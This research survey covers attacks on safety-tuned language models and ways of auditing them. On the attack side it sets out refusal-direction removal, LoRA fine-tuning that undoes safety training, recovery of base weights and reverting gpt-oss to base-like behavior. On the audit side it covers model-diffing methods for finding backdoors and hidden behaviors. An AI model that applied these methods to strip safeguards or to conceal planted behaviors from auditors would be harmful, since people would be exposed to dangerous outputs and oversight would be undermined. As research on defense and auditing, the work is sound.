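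The automated judge in Chang and colleagues' study also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which a human audit corrected to 28%. But when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one, models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs. The largest models had only a billion parameters, because the design needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. The researchers also didn't search for suffixes on the raw base models and try them on the tuned ones. The study shows that a base checkpoint helps determine which prompts its tuned versions will fail on, but not that an attacker can find those prompts from the base alone.

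### The same refusal mechanism in different coordinates

If two pretraining runs lead to different weaknesses, they might also lead to different ways of refusing. Chang and colleagues tested this on twelve tuned models from three pretraining runs on the same data. They computed each model's refusal direction and confirmed that removing it made the model answer most of the plainly harmful requests. Then they removed another model's refusal direction instead, and divided the effect by that of removing the model's own.

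| Direction removed | Average effect, relative to the model's own direction |
|---|---|
| From a model with the same pretraining run | 1.01 |
| From a different run, unchanged | 0.00 |
| From a different run, rotated to match | 0.90 |
| From a different run, with a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts | 0.04 |

Refusal directions from different pretraining runs were almost at right angles, so copying one from one model to another had no effect. To translate a direction between runs, the researchers ran both models on the same harmful and harmless instructions and found the rotation that best lined up their activations. A rotation can't create a refusal direction that wasn't there, so the high score in the third row means that something in the other run's direction carries over. No rotation was necessary between models from the same pretraining run, even though they had been through safety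 training separately, so the base model evidently determines the coordinates in which its tuned versions learn to refuse.

It's less clear that the rotated direction is the same one the model uses. Some rotated directions removed refusal completely even though they lined up only moderately with any candidate direction in the target, while others lined up closely but removed refusal only in part. About half of the data used to fit the rotation came from the chat format's tokens, which are identical in every prompt. Without those tokens, the match for one run's models fell from above 0.9 to between 0.12 and 0.30. The rotation also requires activations from both models, and anyone who has those can compute the target's own refusal direction without using a related model.

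## Returning a tuned model to base behavior

Someone with a tuned model's weights can also train the model further until it behaves like its base again. If the base model is available, it can supply the training target. If the developer never released it, the options are to reconstruct its weights from other models or to train the tuned model on ordinary text and hope the result is close to the base.

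### The base model as teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. With the tuned model as the student and its base as the teacher, training would minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right],$$

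where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, which start out as the tuned model's, $x$ is a prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far.

In the first three-token example, the base model gave "Sure", "The" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tuned model gave them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logits is the student's probabilities minus the base model's. The first step therefore raises the logits of "Sure" and "The" in proportion to 0.45 and 0.25, and lowers the logit of "Sorry" in proportion to 0.70. The gradient reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the base model's, so distillation restores the base model's refusals as well as its compliance, and the student still begins with "Sorry" 20% of the time.

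The loss also erases what post-training added. On a mathematics problem, it pulls a good solution toward whatever the base model would have written. A student that minimized the loss perfectly on every prompt would be a copy of the base model, which the attacker already has. The method is therefore useful only to someone who wants to keep skills from post-training, and it needs an additional measure to preserve them.

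No published experiment seems to have distilled a raw base model into its own safety-tuned version. The closest one used distillation in the opposite direction, to restore safety training. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models to write SQL database queries and mixed 1,500 harmful examples into the training data. They then repaired each compromised model using two teachers. The student copied the original chat model on harmful prompts and the compromised model, which had learned to write SQL, on SQL prompts. The table shows the results when the attack, the repair and the test all used the model's own chat format.

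| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, compromised | Harmful answers, repaired | SQL accuracy, compromised | SQL accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 69.3% | 68.9% |

The original models, which served as the safety teachers, scored zero on the SQL test in this format, so the students kept a skill their teachers lacked. The students also picked up their teachers' safety failures. In a bare prompt format, the original Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 18.6% of requests, and the student repaired in that format gave them to 20.1%.

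*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a similar repair. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. The tuned model was then distilled with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which scored each token of the text the tuned model generated. This brought the instruction-following score back to 83% and raised the score on questions about the documents from 36% to 41%. The teacher was again a post-trained model.

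These results suggest that a student could copy a base model on harmful prompts without losing its skills on other prompts. But an attacker wants those skills in the answers to harmful requests, where the student would be copying the base model. If the copying worked well, those answers would be no better than the base model's own. The method would improve on using the base model directly only if the student learned the base model's tendency to answer without its way of answering, and neither experiment tested for that.

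### Reconstructing base weights from LoRA descendants

When the developer has kept the base model private, its published descendants can sometimes give it away. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, introduced a method called Spectral DeTuning for models fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix it changes, which means a sum of only a few of the pieces that SVD finds. If $n$ descendants come from the same base matrix $W$, then

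$$W_i = W + M_i, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(M_i) \le r, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The attacker sees only the $W_i$. Suppose each of three descendants changed a single, different entry of $W$. At each of those positions, two descendants agree and the third differs, so the attacker can recover the original value from the two that agree. With only two descendants, the attacker could see where they differ but not which one had changed. Real LoRA updates alter nearly every entry, but only along a few directions, so the same reasoning applies to directions instead of entries.

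Spectral DeTuning looks for the $W$ and $M_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| W_i - (W + M_i) \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{rank}(M_i) \le r.$$

Solving for $W$ and every $M_i$ at once is hard, but solving for either is easy when the other is fixed. The method starts with the average of the descendants as its guess for $W$. It subtracts this guess from each descendant and keeps the $r$ largest singular components of the remainder as $M_i$. It then subtracts each $M_i$ from its descendant, averages the results to get a better guess for $W$, and repeats both steps until the guess stops changing. The attacker needs no training data and never has to run the model.

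The attacker doesn't need to know the ranks in advance either. Subtracting one descendant from another cancels $W$ and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two LoRA ranks. With enough such pairs, the attacker can work out the individual ranks. The attacker can also identify a model from a different base, because its difference from the others has full rank.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on image and language models with public base weights so they could measure the error. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error per weight, averaged over layers. A value lower by one means a squared error ten times smaller.

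| Base model and fine-tuning | Descendants used | One descendant | Average of descendants | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, image classification | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, personalized images | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

In the last row, the typical error in a weight is about $10^{-11}$, which makes no practical difference to the output. Averaging the logarithms hides a few layers where the method did badly, but the recovered Mistral models also wrote text very similar to the originals'. A small weight error isn't always enough to make the text similar. In the DPO case, the text matched well only once the attacker had eight descendants.

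These numbers make the conditions look much easier to meet than they are. The method works only on models fine-tuned with LoRA, and Horwitz and colleagues describe recovery from full fine-tuning as probably the hardest case. They knew of no major model released in several versions, each aligned using LoRA. They do point to online marketplaces with many LoRA models that share a base, but those models are usually built from public weights, so an attacker would learn nothing new by recovering the base.

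The equation also limits the method to recovering whatever the descendants have in common. If a developer safety-trains a model and then uses LoRA to make versions for coding, medicine and so on, the shared matrix $W$ belongs to the safety-tuned model, so the method doesn't recover the raw base. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a method for working out which checkpoint in a family is the base, has a related limit in that it can't reconstruct a base that is missing from the checkpoints.

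A developer can also make the method fail on purpose. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon et al., 2026) proposes removing the strongest SVD components from the base weights of a model that runs on phones and moving them into the LoRA adapters, with the keys to the adapters kept in protected hardware. The files on the phone then all lack essential components of $W$, and comparing the files can't recover them. In tests on Stable Diffusion, Spectral DeTuning's error stayed high even with many adapters.

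Retraining was more of a threat. The stripped model scored 0.118 on a measure of how well its images matched their captions, and training on 100,000 examples raised this to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original. That recovers about three quarters of the loss, though the paper describes the result as far below the original. The scheme is meant for commercial models with authorized users. It doesn't suit a developer who wants anyone to be able to run the weights, because that developer can't withhold the key.

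### A base-like version of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduced two open-weight reasoning models in August 2025, but OpenAI did not publish a base version of either. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a Cornell Tech doctoral student and Meta researcher, released a version of the smaller model that continues text as a base model does (VentureBeat, 2025).

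Morris reasoned that if most of what the model had learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a small change should restore its old behavior. He trained a LoRA update with about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion, on about 20,000 ordinary web documents. The resulting model no longer reasoned before answering and produced material that the original refuses to write. It also reproduced three of six book excerpts word for word.

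Morris said that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", meaning the probabilities it gives to text. He did not claim to have found the original weights. His weights are almost certainly different, because such a small update could exactly cancel post-training only if post-training had made an equally small change to the same weights.

Whether he recovered the distribution is a harder question. Training on a collection of text $D$ minimizes

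$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = H(D) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $H(D)$ is the entropy of the text and doesn't depend on the model. In distillation, the target is the base model. Here it is the web documents, and the base model appears nowhere in the formula. The training leads back to the original distribution only to the extent that the original also wrote like those documents. It may not have. VentureBeat mentions critics who thought that OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models heavily on synthetic data, and a base model with that background might write quite differently from the web.

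The best argument for Morris's view is that the training set was small. Twenty thousand documents are far too few to teach a model general knowledge, so the new model's knowledge must come from its original training. But gpt-oss-20b already had that knowledge before the new training, so the fact that the new model still has it doesn't show that it uses it the way the base model did.

The loss of assistant behavior is also weak evidence that a model has returned to its base. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents alone, its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. Those documents were new to the model, so training on plain text can weaken the effects of post-training without restoring the base model. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), a study of oil-drilling reports, tries training the base model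 on the raw text and then adding the resulting update to the instruct model, to avoid disturbing the instruct model's skills.

The new model sometimes still acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a conversation between a human and an assistant. VentureBeat treats this as a remnant of alignment, but many true base models do the same because their training data includes such conversations. The new model can also still work through reasoning tasks in the original gpt-oss chat format, with some loss of quality, which is better evidence that the effects of post-training remain.

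Some tests could narrow the question down without the original base. The most direct would be to apply the same procedure to a tuned model whose base is public, and measure how much of the gap it closes:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{restored}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{tuned}})}.$$

A score near 1 would mean that the procedure nearly restores the base, while a score near 0 would mean that it changes the model in some other way. An unrelated base model trained on similar text would be a useful control, since any two models that generate web-like text will produce somewhat similar outputs. VentureBeat reported that Morris planned to compare the method on instruct models such as Qwen's.

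A second test would restore gpt-oss twice, training one version on web pages and the other on novels, and compare the probabilities they assign to a third kind of text. If the probabilities were similar, the agreement would have to come from something already in the model; if they differed a lot, the choice of training text would have shaped the result. The book excerpts could also be informative with controls, such as having the tuned model and an unrelated base model complete the same passages. VentureBeat reports no such comparison, and well-known books appear in many training sets. On the present evidence, Morris made a new text-completion model that draws on gpt-oss's pretrained knowledge, and how closely it resembles OpenAI's base is unknown.

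### Do models drift back on their own?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that tuned models have a natural tendency, which they call elasticity, to return to their pretraining behavior. Such a tendency would make Morris's result less surprising.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. The model fits a very large pretraining dataset $D_1$ and a much smaller alignment dataset $D_2$. Adding a little new data disturbs the fit to both, and Ji and colleagues derive that the damage is inversely proportional to the size of each dataset:

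$$|D_1|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{(1)} \;\propto\; |D_2|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{(2)}.$$

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, further fine-tuning should damage the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

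The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution of text. It also treats all the data as one combined training set, so training order makes no difference. In practice, developers do alignment training after pretraining, and a model can forget old data when it trains on new data. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why to expect fragility than for predicting how much a given model will change.

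In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning each of three Llama models on three datasets. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones (backward). Training backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to almost 0.1. They conclude that undoing alignment is easier than adding it. But training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, and the earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable text.

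In the second experiment, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost that safety faster, and the decline then leveled off. The early drop was faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. This fits the idea that tuned models are pulled back toward their pretrained behavior, but the unsafe answers also pushed the models in that direction, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

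Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, gave base models safety training and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The models still became less safe, and the decline was faster when the safety data had been less varied.

Their theory explains this without any reference to the pretraining data. In its simplest form, further training pushes the rate of safe answers by an amount proportional to

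$$-\,p_{\text{safe}} \sum_i s_i^2 \;+\; p_{\text{unsafe}} \sum_i u_i^2,$$

plus a term for the new data. Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the chances that the answer will turn out safe or unsafe, and $s_i$ and $u_i$ are the probabilities of each next token in the two cases. The sums measure how concentrated those probabilities are. Suppose that a model answers safely 90% of the time, that its safe answers open with one of two equally likely tokens, and that its unsafe answers open with one of ten. The sums are 0.5 and 0.1, and the push is $-0.45 + 0.01 = -0.44$, toward less safety. If the safe answers also had ten equally likely openings, the push would be only $-0.08$. Chat models that open nearly every refusal in the same few words, as Llama-2 does, are on the fragile side of this comparison.

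The formula works in both directions, so a model that is nearly always unsafe should be just as easy to push back toward safety. Huang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained models on misaligned answers and then on harmless ones. The harmless answers removed most of the bad behavior within a few steps. This weakens the claim that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior in particular. Any behavior learned in a short, narrow fine-tuning run may be unstable, whether it is good or bad.

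They also found that a model can return to its old behavior while remaining changed internally. They trained models toward a behavior, reversed it until the score was near its starting level, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned. Relearning speed could also be used to test the gpt-oss model. If it learned to refuse much faster than ordinary base models do, it would probably still carry traces of its safety training.

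All of this comes from short runs on models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues could not directly measure the forces in their theory. A return to base behavior also wouldn't remove all safety from a model such as Qwen3-8B, because its base checkpoint had already had safety training. Huang and colleagues left that model out of their safety tests for this reason. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity idea from whole datasets to individual training examples.

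### Removing refusals without a base model

An attacker who only wants fewer refusals has had simpler options for years. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 fine-tuning what was then the most capable open-weight model. Afterward it refused 5 of 520 AdvBench requests, or about 1%, and its refusals on a second set of 783 requests fell from 744 to 5. Its MMLU score went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its HellaSwag score from 0.82 to 0.83.

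That is a lower refusal rate than many base models have, with no measured loss of general ability. But the 2023 result measures only how often the model refused, not whether its harmful answers were correct.

The developer of a newer technique had reported that removing the refusal direction from a model's weights was increasingly failing on recent models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested that report in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer models, with Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B among the newer ones. After removal, an automated judge counted the remaining refusals on 972 harmful prompts.

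With methods that remove refusal directions, the newer model's remaining refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With the newer technique, which optimizes the weights without looking for a direction, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Only the increase for the OLMo pair under the direction-based methods was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. For Gemma, the increase came entirely from requests for malicious code, and on public test sets the newer model had fewer remaining refusals than the older one.

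Young's figures for the optimization technique come from a single run per model, and nobody has checked the judge against human labels on models edited this way. Every model also got the same limited search budget, so a high remaining refusal rate means the edit didn't work well within that budget. An attacker who searched longer might still succeed.

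## Comparing checkpoints to audit a model

An earlier checkpoint may be more useful to an auditor than to an attacker, who can remove refusals without a base model. Ordinary safety tests check for faults someone has already thought of. An attack success rate measures refusals. Even Checkpoint-GCG, which uses earlier checkpoints to find weaknesses in a defense, searches only for prompts that produce an output chosen in advance. If fine-tuning also made a model flatter its users, neither test would show it.

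Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a model to reviewing software. A programmer approving an update to a million-line program reads only the 50 lines that changed. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks by comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint. This is harder than reviewing code because post-training slightly changes nearly every weight.

To find out what an extra round of training did to a chat model, an auditor would do better to compare it with the same chat model before that round than with the raw base model, because the change is easier to isolate. Most of the experiments below use a chat model as the reference.

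### Amplifying what training changed

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a test with 1,000 tries will miss it about 90% of the time. The interpretability company Goodfire proposed a way to make such answers more common in August 2025. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* runs the models from before and after training on the same text and samples each next token from exaggerated logits:

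$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}}).$$

Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, so this is the same as

$$\pi_{\text{amplified}} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\text{before}}^{\alpha}},$$

which is the formula for emulated disalignment with the two models swapped. Amplification therefore pushes the output further in the direction that training took.

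Suppose a harmful answer always opens with a certain token, and training raised that token's probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 while hardly changing the others. Training multiplied the probability by 100, so setting $\alpha = 1$ multiplies it by about 100 again, to roughly 1 in 100. An auditor would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the answer, instead of about 30,000. If both models had given the token a probability of 1 in 10,000, amplification would not have changed it. The gains also multiply over successive tokens, so even a small $\alpha$ can have a large effect on a long answer.

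Goodfire tried this on three small problems.

| Behavior | $\alpha$ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to an unrelated question, after fine-tuning on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoored model's hostile phrase, without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

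The second case, OLMo 2 1B, is the most useful to a developer. The model never complied before reinforcement learning and complied 1 time in 100 after it. Amplification revealed the problem a twentieth of the way through the run, when ordinary sampling still found no compliance. But it overestimated the final rate by a factor of four, which fits Goodfire's warning that the method detects behaviors but can't measure how common they are.

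The evidence for that case is thin, though, because it comes from one fairly mild request, for a hurtful remark about a birthday party, at the very strong setting of $\alpha = 20$. Goodfire doesn't report applying the same setting to training that left compliance unchanged, so it is unclear how often amplification this strong would break refusals for other reasons. The backdoor result depends on the backdoor changing the logits even when the trigger is absent, which a perfect backdoor would not do. Both backdoored models Goodfire tried occasionally produced the phrase without a trigger even under ordinary sampling.

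### Finding the words that training favors

Too much amplification makes the text incoherent, and a behavior whose tokens are still very unlikely after training may need more amplification than the model can tolerate. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this problem by not generating any text. They run both models over ordinary web pages and compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

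for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, where $\ell^v(x)$ is the logit that a model gives to $v$ after the text $x$. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often each token appears across the lists. Their recommended settings use 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists. After fine-tuning on cake recipes, a model may give "cake" a slightly higher logit even in the middle of a weather report. It would almost never write the word there, but the word would turn up on many lists.

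The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, and to hide those beliefs. The most frequent tokens included ones related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was near the top, which matched a belief that reward models give recipes higher ratings if they contain chocolate. The four most frequent tokens were forms of "AI", which suggests the common theme. The results also varied with the text used. Spanish and multilingual text brought up color words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, while a set of mathematics problems exposed a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

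This would be less informative to an auditor than to the researchers, who already had the list of beliefs. An auditor would see "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and have to guess what the model believed about them. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a belief about answers to mathematics questions, and with 52 beliefs on such varied subjects, a few matches could easily be coincidence. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first step because it produces leads for an auditor to follow up.

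They also tried to separate several changes in one model by grouping tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, this gave a group of baking words, a group of coding words, and a group of fragments of capitalized words. The third group came from headings in the training documents, so it reflects something the model really learned, although a safety auditor would have little interest in it.

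### Features that only one model has

A list of words shows which subjects training favored, but not what the model does with them. Researchers who want more detail often describe activations with a sparse autoencoder, a large dictionary of directions that approximates each activation as a sum of only a few entries. Ideally each entry, or feature, corresponds to a recognizable concept. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models together:

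$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active on the text $x$. This value is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction $d_j$ for the feature. The formulas leave out a constant term. If the base model's direction has length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, so chat training presumably created it.

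Early crosscoders found many such features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of those they examined weren't new. The problem lay in the penalty that keeps the number of active features small,

$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right),$$

which can go wrong in two ways.

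First, it can erase a weak version of a feature. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. If $f_j$ stays at 1 and the penalty has weight 0.4, the best length $d$ for a concept of true strength $s$ minimizes $(s-d)^2 + 0.4d$, which gives $d = s - 0.2$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore has length 0.8 and the base direction has length 0, so the concept looks new even though the base model already had it.

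Second, the dictionary can list a shared concept twice. With $f_j = 1$ and both directions of length 1, a single shared feature adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature active on the same texts also add 2 in total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version, and the chat-only copy looks like a product of chat training.

Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that allows only a fixed number of active features per text on average. Training then no longer favors short directions, and two features for the same concept both count toward the limit. They compared the two versions of the crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat model. The original version produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, but most of these also helped to explain the base model's activations. Most of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK version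 did not. The BatchTopK features included some for false information and personal questions, and several for refusal that responded to different triggers. The refusal features fit the earlier evidence that tuning builds part of the refusal mechanism.

A crosscoder still tends to favor shared features, since a single dictionary entry for a shared feature helps reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving a section of the dictionary for each model. Anthropic's diff tool uses this method, which can compare models with different architectures and no common ancestor. It is therefore an option for a model such as gpt-oss-20b, whose developer never published a base.

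Reserving a section also creates false alarms. A reserved feature can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction, so it will appear exclusive even if both models have it. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them present in only one model, the reserved sections found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a problem is worse than checking a harmless feature. Whether it is depends on how much work the checking takes. Anthropic notes that one comparison can turn up thousands of features, perhaps only a few of which matter.

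To check exclusivity in real models, the researchers used a separately fitted linear map to translate a feature's direction from one model into the other. They added the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated direction to the second's, and had a Claude model judge how similar the answers were. If the translated direction had a different effect, the second model probably lacked the concept. Features from the reserved sections got the top exclusivity score more often than those from a standard crosscoder.

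The tool found three features that researchers could connect to behavior:

- Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers suppressed it, the models discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre.
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it led to claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.
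- In gpt-oss-20b, a copyright feature controlled some refusals. Without it the model tried to reproduce song lyrics, although it mostly made them up, and with too much of it the model treated a sandwich recipe as copyrighted.

The Llama result is the weakest because it includes no evidence that the model's ordinary answers depend on the feature. The two political features turned up reliably, in five of five and four of five attempts respectively. But these comparisons used models from different developers, so they can't show whether a feature came from pretraining or safety training, or whether anyone intended it.

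### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

For some models an auditor doesn't need a dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions:

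$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_n)\right).$$

They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into the tokens it most resembled, which for the baking model included "culinary". Separately, they added a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the model's activations during ordinary conversations. When asked for a joke about a barista, the baking model then produced text about a method for baking cakes.

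To test whether such clues help, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the general subject.

| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues from the activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
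| Clues from the activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The researchers' main objection to their own results is that such models are unrealistically easy to read. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the corresponding part from the earlier model. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and, for two of the three models tested, better on ordinary web text, as expected if the trace were a form of overfitting.

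Mixing ordinary web text into the training data also weakened the trace. One part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data made a considerable difference, and with equal amounts no agent averaged above 2. In some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, the web text also weakened the false beliefs, so there was less to find. Broad chat training left few traces or none. The 91% in the table therefore does not estimate how well an auditor could interpret the difference between a commercial chat model and its base.

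A raw base model can be a good enough reference for finding a narrow change. The agent did about equally well when the researchers compared models that held false beliefs with the raw base instead of the chat model those models had started from. The large changes from chat training didn't hide the smaller, narrower change made afterward.

The traces in the output probabilities seem to survive mixing better. Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on models trained on up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data, and Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio. An agent given those tokens also scored higher than one given the activation clues. But these models had a planted subject, and the method has not yet been tested on a change as varied as a developer's whole post-training.

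### Reading the change in weights

*Watch the Weights* searched for behaviors among the strongest directions of the weight difference Δ. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, goes further and keeps only the single strongest direction in each weight matrix:

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

In the earlier two-by-two example, this would keep the piece of strength 5 and drop the one of strength 0.5. If fine-tuning concentrates a planted behavior in the strongest piece and spreads its side effects over the weaker pieces, removing the weaker pieces should make the behavior easier to see.

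The test used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built for comparing audit methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and doesn't admit to it when asked. Keeping only the strongest direction worked much better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behavior from synthetic documents, but it was hardly better than the baseline on those that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that document-trained models are easier to audit in general, so the method helped most on the models that were already easier to audit. Developers also rely heavily on example conversations in post-training, so the weak result is more relevant to released chat models.

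The same paper found that exaggerating the difference between two models' logits worked about as well. This method can also use a reference model with a safety prompt in place of the earlier checkpoint, much as Zhou and colleagues contrasted a model with itself under different prompts. An auditor who can't get the base model may therefore have a partial substitute.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe its own weight difference. They start from one model and make thousands of fine-tuned versions $M_i$, each with a known change $y_i$. They then train a single LoRA adapter $A$ that works with all of them, by minimizing

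$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q),$$

where $q$ is a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?" and $\oplus$ means adding the adapter to the model. To audit a new fine-tune of the same original model, one adds the adapter and asks the question. The comparison with the original is implicit, but the auditor needs the original's weights to make the training examples.

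In the first experiment, each version had a favorite topic that it brought up only if the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on another 100. Its answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on 20 ordinary questions. The score stayed above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger the adapter had never seen. In the second experiment, the versions had learned to write stories about a fictional news event, and a new adapter recovered the headline better than a language model that summarized one of the stories.

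But the adapter from either experiment was essentially useless in the other. Each adapter had learned to answer one question about one kind of change, so an auditor would have to know roughly what had changed before choosing an adapter, which removes much of the reason for comparing models. Adapters trained on LoRA changes did generalize to full fine-tuning, well for Gemma3-4B and less well for Qwen3-4B. Goel and colleagues hope that training on many more kinds of change will help.

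### Do specialized methods beat simple ones?

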